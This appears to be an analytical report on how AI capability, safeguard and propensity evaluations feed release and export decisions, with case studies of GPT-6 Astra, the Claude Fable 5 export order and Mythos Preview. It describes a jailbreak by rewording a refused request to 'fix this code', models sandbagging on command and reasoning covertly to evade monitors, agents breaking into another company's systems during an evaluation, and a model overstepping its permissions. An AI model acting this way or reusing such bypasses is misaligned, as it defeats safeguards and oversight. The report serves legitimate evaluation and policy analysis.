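# How far AI capability evaluations can be trusted in decisions to release, withhold or export a model

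## What capability evaluations are and which decisions rest on them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests on new models, as do government institutes in the United States and Britain. They do so mainly to find out whether a model could help someone cause grave harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The results can inform a developer's decision to release the model, restrict it to a few customers or hold it back, and a government's decision to bar foreign users from it.

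Developers usually publish capability results alongside results from safeguard and propensity evaluations. Safeguard evaluations measure how well a model's refusals, and the filters and monitoring around it, stop people from misusing it. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do without being asked, such as breaking rules to finish a task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, includes examples of all three. In the capability tests, Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser. In the safeguard tests, it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test propensity, OpenAI planted forbidden targets near a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

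A model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it, and a new jailbreak can bring the explanation out. A good safeguard result therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. Testers often measure capability on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training to refuse, for this reason.

### One test from start to finish

The virology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of how a worry about harm becomes a decision. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and safety judgements.)

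A model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, but nobody can test that directly. OpenAI therefore began with the hypothesis that novices are held back today by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, particularly in working out why an experiment has failed. As a proxy for this skill, it used 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists and provided by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so blind guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

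The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Written questions need little of this, but tests in which the model has to act need much more, and the harness's design affects their scores. In ExploitBench, for example, the model works on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. It receives the source code, a short description of each flaw and debugging tools, and it gets five attempts. A flaw counts as fully solved if the model manages to run code of its choice on the target in any one attempt. The score therefore reflects the best of five runs, which makes sense if a real attacker could also try again. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability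 a test shows and the ability a determined user could get from the same model.

Astra scored 55.78% on the virology questions. That score is hard to interpret without a threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the developer says it will restrict the model or add safeguards. SecureBio had given its questions to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%; the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% for its "indicative threshold", so a model reaches the threshold when it outscores roughly four in five experts. The company ran three other tests of the same skill and also based their thresholds on expert scores.

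| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra's raw scores crossed two of the four lines. OpenAI counted three, because it treats refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper bound. It also noted that two of the tests may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. It therefore decided, as a precaution, to treat Astra as having "High" biological capability, which obliges it to keep strong safeguards in place. OpenAI used four different tests for the next level up, "Critical", and Astra crossed none of the lines.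 OpenAI acknowledged that it had struggled to set a line at all for three of those four tests, and that it had relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

None of these four tests measured uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with the tools they already had. The tests compared a model with experts on written questions, but the worry is that a model could help a novice do the work in a laboratory. OpenAI allowed for this limitation when it wrote that further wet-lab studies might change its conclusion.

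### Who runs the tests, and what they hand over

Developers run most of the tests and have the fullest access to the model. Their decision-makers also see more than the public does. OpenAI, for example, gave its internal reviewers a safeguards report on Astra and published a summary that left out details that could help attackers.

Developers also engage outside firms and non-profits, which typically deliver scores and expert opinion on one subject. SecureBio tested early versions of Astra, including a helpful-only one, with OpenAI's filters switched off. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's own virology test, close to OpenAI's figure, although SecureBio excludes refused questions, while OpenAI counts them as either wrong or right. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In November 2026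 OpenAI went further and signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who will work with its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get access to unreleased models, training data and staff. They will mostly study how models behave and whether monitoring would catch bad behaviour, so their reports will add more evidence on propensity and safeguards than on capability. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

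Government testers give decision-makers an often partial view from outside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before and after release. For OpenAI's Astra card, it ran four tests related to monitoring. It found, among other things, that Astra could solve mathematics problems about 31 minutes long without writing out any reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could let it evade monitors. It also said that it had not tested whether Astra does evade them, had not managed to complete tests in which the model acts over many steps, and had done less in-depth work because time was limited. A minister or executive who read only the conclusion would get a stronger impression than UK AISI intended.

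The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). It tests models and has drafted guidance on what a test report should contain. Under the draft, as summarised in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how someone will use the result, say whether the benchmark measures that directly or only measures a proxy, and report the uncertainty around each score.

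### How developers turn results into action

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities, and commits the company not to deploy a model that crosses them until its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, High requires safeguards before deployment and Critical requires them during development as well; an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and management decides. The framework gives little detail on the tests, as the critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains,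 referring readers to the system cards instead. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was under way, after OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before release to outsiders.

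Anthropic's policy once worked in a similar way. Its first version, from September 2023, paired defined capability levels with the mitigations each would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is organised mainly around a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which are subject to rules on publication, redaction and external review. A test result now serves more as evidence in a written argument about risk than as a trigger for a fixed response. GovAI's researchers thought it better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but they said the value of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out.

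### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker who relies on a test can miss a danger by judging a model safe when it has the dangerous ability. They can also raise a false alarm by judging a model dangerous when it is not, or when it adds nothing to what people can already get elsewhere.

Astra's result in the third row of the table above could lead to either error, depending on how refusals are counted. Astra scored 63.33% on the tacit-knowledge test, well under the 80% threshold, but 90% when refusals are counted as correct, as OpenAI does. If it knew the answers to the questions it refused, the raw score understates a dangerous ability that a jailbreak might release. If it would have got most of those questions wrong, the adjusted score overstates its ability. Counting refusals as correct therefore makes missed dangers less likely and false alarms more likely. Lowering the threshold has the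 same effect, because it catches more of the dangerous models and more of the harmless ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each error would do, which varies from one decision to another. Better tests can reduce both errors at once, but a different threshold on the same test cannot.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

A success in a capability test is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model does something dangerous once, under fair conditions, then it can do it, whereas a failure shows only that it did not do it with the prompts, tools and budget used in that attempt. OpenAI acknowledges this in the Astra card, where it calls its results a lower bound and lists longer runs, further training and different harnesses as things that might reveal more.

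In Irregular's tests, Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Those results alone would suggest that Astra falls short of the Critical level. But when OpenAI's own experts gave it up to 64 sub-agents and many hours, it broke out of a hardened browser and took over a hardened operating system. The two findings are compatible because the targets and conditions differed, and the successes are stronger evidence of what Astra can do.

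How much a success shows depends on whether the test conditions were fair. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but in one task it failed with the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that the score partly reflected memory and built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. In the browser exercise, the first success came after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts had a success against the official release only after Astra spent another 12 hours adapting the attack. Even a success under fair conditions is direct evidence only about the system tested. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and it still takes judgement to generalise from one browser and one operating system to many.

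Failures are harder to interpret, partly because a model can underperform on purpose (sandbagging). When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The company concluded that it probably could not detect covert sandbagging reliably. Developers nonetheless infer from a model's failure to do something that it lacks the ability. OpenAI had Astra try to solve mathematics problems secretly while writing code, found that a monitor with a full view always noticed, and inferred that the model probably cannot hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls this one of several unjustified claims about the model's limits. The objection seems fair if the claim is meant generally, though the test does show that one direct attempt failed.

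This asymmetry also explains why developers often say they "cannot rule out" a capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra met the threshold. The August statement meant that the tests so far had not shown Astra to be below the threshold. This can happen because a model is very strong, or because the tests are saturated or too few, so an evaluator with poor tests could say the same of almost any model. The September statement was a claim about Astra itself, based on attacks that worked. Being unable to rule out a capability can still be a sound reason for precautions, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra between the two statements, but it is not proof that the model had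 the capability.

### Decisions that can and cannot be undone

The same evidence may justify one decision but not another, because some mistakes are easier to correct. A limited release is the easiest to reverse, because a developer that knows its users can watch them closely and end their access. OpenAI, for example, first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber functions.

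General release through a service reaches far more people, but the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can still tighten filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model, though it cannot undo attacks already carried out or take back instructions already saved. OpenAI concedes that Astra's misalignment monitor, which runs while the model works, might not step in until after a harmful action.

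An export limit, such as the export order of 2026, keeps a model from foreign users. A government can lift the limit if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared, but foreign users may not recover the months of work they lost, and any customers who moved to a competitor may not return.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the only step that nobody can reverse. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Outsiders can also keep improving their prompts, tools and training methods for years, so if a test finds no dangerous ability before publication, that result has to remain true whatever they try later.

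## Case reports: an export order and three release holds

Between April and September 2026, American developers held back three advanced models in whole or in part, and the US government forced two others off the market worldwide. Tests played a part in all four decisions, but they measured different things, and outsiders could check much less of the evidence in some cases than in others.

### The export order of 12 June

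Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block access to the most dangerous of these abilities. They included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

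Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. But according to a Washington Post report cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

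On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told senior officials that his researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. (Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.) Accounts differ on how the subject came up. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy raised it on a call about something else, while Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, cite a person who said that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Officials then checked the findings with the NSA, and a White House official told Cai and Haslett that the officials felt they had "proof".

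The next day, according to Anthropic's side, officials telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on three calls that the bypass was narrow. Officials were not persuaded, and the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. In the order, as quoted by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. US rules also treat giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

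Lutnick's letter gave no reasons and only cited the laws he was using. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the order as an "is informed" requirement, a notice from the Commerce Department telling a single company that it needs a licence. Such a notice can go out without the sign-off from other departments that ordinary licence applications need, as Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July. Anthropic wrote on the evening of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence, so the most drastic restriction yet on a commercial AI model took effect without a written account of the test behind it.

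### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an older Claude model, Opus, for a security review of the code, which Fable 5 declined to do. The researchers then changed the request to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the models' output into scripts for testing the repairs.

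A script that tests a repair usually has to trigger the original flaw, so it can also help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris still thought the researchers had only asked for what defenders ask for every day. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes her calling the method "Defense Oriented Prompting". Whether or not "jailbreak" is the right word, the researchers got Fable 5 to comply by rewording a request it had refused.

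The finding concerned the safeguards rather than a new ability in the underlying model, which Anthropic had advertised as exceptionally good at hacking. A decision-maker needed to know how much of that ability the rewording would give an ordinary user, and whether the user could get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic tried to answer the second part by running the tasks on other models. It reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration, and it listed eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. If this is correct, the reported technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models on the market, and the export order did not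 stop foreign attackers from using Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and its post leaves out the prompts, the number of attempts and the success rates. "Could" might mean that a model succeeded on the first try or once in fifty tries. Outside support is also weaker than it first appears. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026), a group of security experts argued that AI systems had been finding bugs and generating working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". But Moussouris, who signed it, writes that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so they could speak with authority about what other models can do but not about what Amazon had shown.

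Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a very different account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. It gives no technical detail, and Axios reported only that at least five other companies had called officials. Anthropic's account is better supported than Fox Business' because it names the models and the tasks, and someone who read the report broadly agrees with it.

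Even so, the retest doesn't show whether "fix this code" gave access to Fable's exceptional abilities. Anthropic describes the flaws in Amazon's test as simple, and a task that eight models can all solve can't show how much more the strongest of them could do. A test of those abilities would have had to use code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but it does not describe a test of this kind.

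### The government's case

Officials were mainly worried about future jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that the administration feared users would gain access to abilities that Anthropic itself had called dangerous, and that Amazon's report convinced officials that such jailbreaks were close. This would explain why the comparison with weaker models did not persuade them. One official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this reasoning, a weak safeguard on a very capable model is alarming even if the first output to get past it is harmless. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* similarly says that if Fable's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the risks could be large enough to prompt intervention in other technologies.

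There was some reason to expect stronger attacks. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes tests in which, as of January 2026, attackers had made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's defences over more than 1,700 hours and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. In February, UK AISI developed a new method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that made closed models easier to attack. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

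The two sides therefore disagreed more about what a narrow bypass proves than about the future. Testers find narrow bypasses in both well-protected and badly protected models, so finding one is weak evidence of how well a model is protected. Anthropic argued that routinely withdrawing models on such evidence would halt nearly all releases across the industry. That seems right in general. The government could answer that this bypass took only an ordinary three-word request, and that a bypass this easy is more worrying than one that takes weeks of expert work. Neither side published a measurement of how much the request would help an attacker.

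The second part of the government's case concerned Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and damaged trust. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access instead of dismissing the fault as isolated. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that he had refused, and that they had then acted reluctantly. Anthropic's side denies refusing to fix anything and says the first call came without details.

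A developer's attitude affects the risk, since safeguards need constant repair. But that attitude is a separate question from whether the model was dangerous, and an afternoon of phone calls about an undisclosed threat is a poor way to assess the developer's attitude.

Other worries had little to do with testing. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan notes that the evidence for this is unclear, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it. Officials had also objected to a South Korean telecommunications company on Anthropic's list of Mythos users, and Anthropic says it cut off a company's access soon after the government asked. These concerns might explain why the order covered Mythos 5,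 although the alarm was about Fable's safeguards.

The government has not published enough to show how much testing it did before it acted. Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. In a later Axios article, a US official said the government ran its own tests once it saw that the problem needed attention. Less than a day passed between Jassy's conversations and the 90-minute deadline, so the evaluation at that stage may have been little more than a reading of Amazon's results.

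### How the order ended

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but talks reached an impasse two days later. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that Anthropic had come to prove that the problem was already solved, and that CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate. According to press accounts in Herrera and Nolan, officials asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible with current models.

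The government then lifted the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Fable 5 stayed under restriction. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could control who received it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

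Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company admits that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's retest. For the simple flaws in Amazon's report, the fix may therefore have changed which model answers more than it changed what a user can learn. The classifier would matter more for difficult flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

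Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account, not a published CAISI finding. It also seems to conflict with the US official's account, in which CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first round of changes. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but wanted this particular weakness fixed. A short public report from CAISI would have cleared this up.

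The reversal doesn't prove that the order was a mistake, because by the end of June the safeguards were different and Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for its tests and more information about jailbreaks. Amazon's technique, as demonstrated, seems to have given attackers nothing new, and in that sense the order does look like a false alarm. The evidence for that comes mostly from Anthropic, but nobody has published a detailed rebuttal. The record doesn't show whether a worse jailbreak would have followed without the order. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak by 30 June, but the public had no access to the model for most of that time.

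### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that "jailbreak" could mean anything from a trivial lapse to the collapse of all safeguards. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

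| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models give the same help | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability only | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

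Assessors score capability gain first, and a zero ends the assessment at CJS-0. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a very serious real-world flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output from the same model would score zero. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

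Given Anthropic's retest, Amazon's finding would probably score CJS-0 by this method. Its other scores would hardly matter, even though the wording was simple and is now famous. This shows a weakness in the scale, which rates what a jailbreak has been shown to unlock. A technique tried only on easy code gets a low score even if it would work on hard code. The assessor could correct for this by raising the score, but only if they suspect a problem. Requiring a trial on difficult targets before giving any new technique a zero would be safer. The draft also leaves a lot to the scorer's judgment, and a developer and a government might well have scored the June report differently.

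Still, with the scale, both sides would have had to address the same question. Anthropic could have said the capability gain was zero, and officials would have had to name a task where there was a gain.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a hold based on capability

The dispute over Fable 5 grew out of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to announce Claude Mythos Preview but keep it from the general public. Anthropic had used the model to search real software for unknown vulnerabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable AI*, the company claimed the model had found severe ones in "every major operating system and web browser", including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. Herrera and Nolan add that the model could link several vulnerabilities into a complete attack without human help.

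The comparison here was with human experts, who had studied some of the same open-source code for decades. This is strong evidence of its kind. A model can't recall an undiscovered flaw from its training data, as it might a published one, and a flaw in a real browser is closer to the feared harm than an exam question is. But the claim leaves out things a decision-maker would want to know, such as how many of the model's reports were wrong, what the search cost, and whether a slightly older model with the same tools and budget would have found many of the same flaws.

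Outsiders could check only the vulnerabilities that software owners had repaired and disclosed, because publishing the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic gave the model to 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, and then, in consultation with US security agencies, to about 40 more software companies. This was meant to let them repair their own products before attackers had a similar tool. The partners could judge the model on their own code, so they were better placed than the public to confirm or dispute Anthropic's claims.

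Later events support the decision in part. US officials began treating Mythos as the threshold above which a model needed government attention, though that may reflect Anthropic's claims as much as any independent test. Sceptics pointed out that less capable models were also dangerous. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". His example does not show that the hold was unnecessary, because taking over one machine in a demonstration is much easier than finding unknown flaws in every major browser.

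The benefit of such a hold shrinks with time. Moussouris expected many other models, including foreign ones with published weights, to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she was right, the hold gave defenders little more than a head start, and its value depends on how many flaws they repaired. By June Anthropic was willing to offer a Mythos-class model to everyone because it had decided that its safeguards were now good enough, not because it had found the ability less dangerous than it thought in April. The release therefore depended on evidence about the safeguards, and Amazon's report called that evidence into question.

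### GPT-6 Astra: a hold before the tests were finished

In August, OpenAI restricted its own work on GPT-6 Astra while it was still unsure whether the model had Critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, it concluded from Astra's attacks on hardened systems that the model did have them. At release, it limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

In the decisive tests, OpenAI's experts compared Astra with the company's previous model and with its own written definition of Critical capability. They did not measure how much Astra would add to what skilled attackers can already do with other tools. In the Fable 5 case, the comparison with other tools determined how serious the finding looked. It probably matters less for Astra, because working attacks on hardened systems are rare and valuable no matter who else can produce them, but how much Astra would add remains unknown.

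The public could read far more about this decision than about the export order. OpenAI published scores, described the test conditions and admitted flaws, including that the browser build Astra first defeated was missing protections. The security company Irregular contributed its own results, some less alarming than OpenAI's. An outsider still could not repeat the key attacks without access to Astra with its safeguards off, a large computing budget and people able to direct the work.

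The September results support the August precaution, since the ability that OpenAI could not exclude was present. But those results come from OpenAI itself, and a good outcome is not enough to show that a decision was sound. A better argument for the precaution is that it would have been reasonable even if the later tests had found nothing, because OpenAI would have lost only a few weeks on an unreleased model. The government also feared something it could not rule out, worse jailbreaks in Fable 5, but acting on that fear meant withdrawing a product that, by Anthropic's account, was already deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

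Whether limiting the cyber functions was the right response depends on what the restricted version of Astra allows people to do and on whether the trusted testers misuse the full version. Neither can be determined from attacks built in a laboratory in August.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a hold based on behaviour

The last case is the least documented. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably keep to what its instructions permitted in internal safety tests.

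That is a finding about propensity, so a single instance is less conclusive than it would be in a capability evaluation. One lapse shows that the behaviour is possible, but the decision depends on how often it happens, how much harm each instance could do and whether the test resembles real use. Testers do not necessarily learn more by applying more pressure, since a model that oversteps only under strange prompts may be safe in normal work. A good result is also hard to trust if the model can detect the test and behaves better because of it.

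The remedy also differs. A developer can limit a dangerous cyber ability to trusted customers, because the main worry is a malicious user. This offers less protection against a model that oversteps its instructions, since it may do so while working for an honest customer. The developer has to retrain the model, restrict what it can access or supervise it closely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July, which gave the company reason to take this risk seriously and makes its decision more plausible. But the incident involved other models, so it can't confirm a test result for this one.

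The tests compared the model's actions with its permissions, so they did not depend on a level of expert skill. It would help to know how GPT-6.1 Astra's rate of violations compared with its predecessor's. GPT-6 Astra had left the forbidden targets alone in all of OpenAI's tests. If the later tests were similar, a clean result for one version did not carry over to the next, and developers would need to repeat propensity tests after every round of training. Outsiders cannot check this, or tell how close the decision was, from a press report of internal tests. Because the release did not go ahead, public use could not provide later evidence for or against the hold.

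### What four chosen cases can show

These four cases help show how test results turn into decisions, but they can't be used to estimate how often such decisions are right. This section covers them because they were prominent, and it leaves out hundreds of quieter releases. Even a random sample of four would be too small, because a process that is wrong half the time would still get four decisions in a row right about once in 16 tries.

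The selection also includes only cases in which somebody restricted the model, so each decision could be correct or a false alarm, but hardly a missed danger. Anyone who judged capability evaluations by these cases alone would therefore conclude that excessive caution is the main risk. Restricting a model also removes much of the evidence that could show whether the restriction was needed, as happened during the three weeks without Fable 5.

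A single case can still disprove a general claim. The export order shows that a government may withdraw a model on evidence about its safeguards, without a new finding about its abilities. The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that a developer may hold back a model because of its behaviour. A policy that considered only capability thresholds would not have accounted for either decision.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic was already able to report that GPT-5.5 showed the same level of capability as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Before sending the letter, officials could have asked CAISI to run the same prompts on a few rival models, which would have tested Anthropic's defence. They could also have asked it to try "fix this code" on much harder code, to see whether the government's fear was justified.

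## Statistical theory: how much uncertainty a test score carries

If CAISI had run Amazon's prompts on rival models in June, it would have got a count for each model, such as three successes in ten attempts. That count gives only an estimate of the model's true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if testing continued forever. Decision-makers can use statistical theory to work out how far the estimate might be from the true rate.

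### What ten runs can show

UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10, so the model appears to have become twice as good.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. For 3 successes in 10, the exact interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate at the lower end would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model at the upper end would succeed three or fewer times only about 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps much of the first.

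Fisher's exact test gives the probability that randomly splitting the 20 runs, nine of them successes, into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least as large as the one between three and six. That probability is about 37% (p = 0.37), so chance could easily explain the difference. This doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. Even if their true success rates were 30% and 60%, two sets of ten runs would produce a p-value below 0.05, the usual standard, only about one time in eight. With 30 runs each and the same observed proportions, p would fall to about 0.04.

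AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do. The newer version also supported this conclusion by completing Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both results suggest a real improvement, but ten runs per range are too few to estimate its size precisely.

Comparisons between companies' models have the same problem. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which ties it with the first version of Mythos Preview. The second version did better, but by a margin that chance could explain. A US official had defended the June export order by saying that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. These runs can't show whether GPT-5.5 surpassed that bar.

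Larger tests can settle such questions. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a gap far larger than chance would produce if the challenges are reasonably independent. Testers can also learn more from each run by recording partial progress. In its first ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, which distinguishes it from a model that always fails at step five, even if neither finishes.

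### What clean results prove

If a model fails all ten runs, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from zero to about 31%, because a model with a true success rate of 31% would still fail ten times in a row about 2.5% of the time. When only the upper end matters, as when someone wants to show that a model is safe, analysts usually put the whole 5% allowance for error on that side. This lowers the bound to 26%, but even that is compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four.

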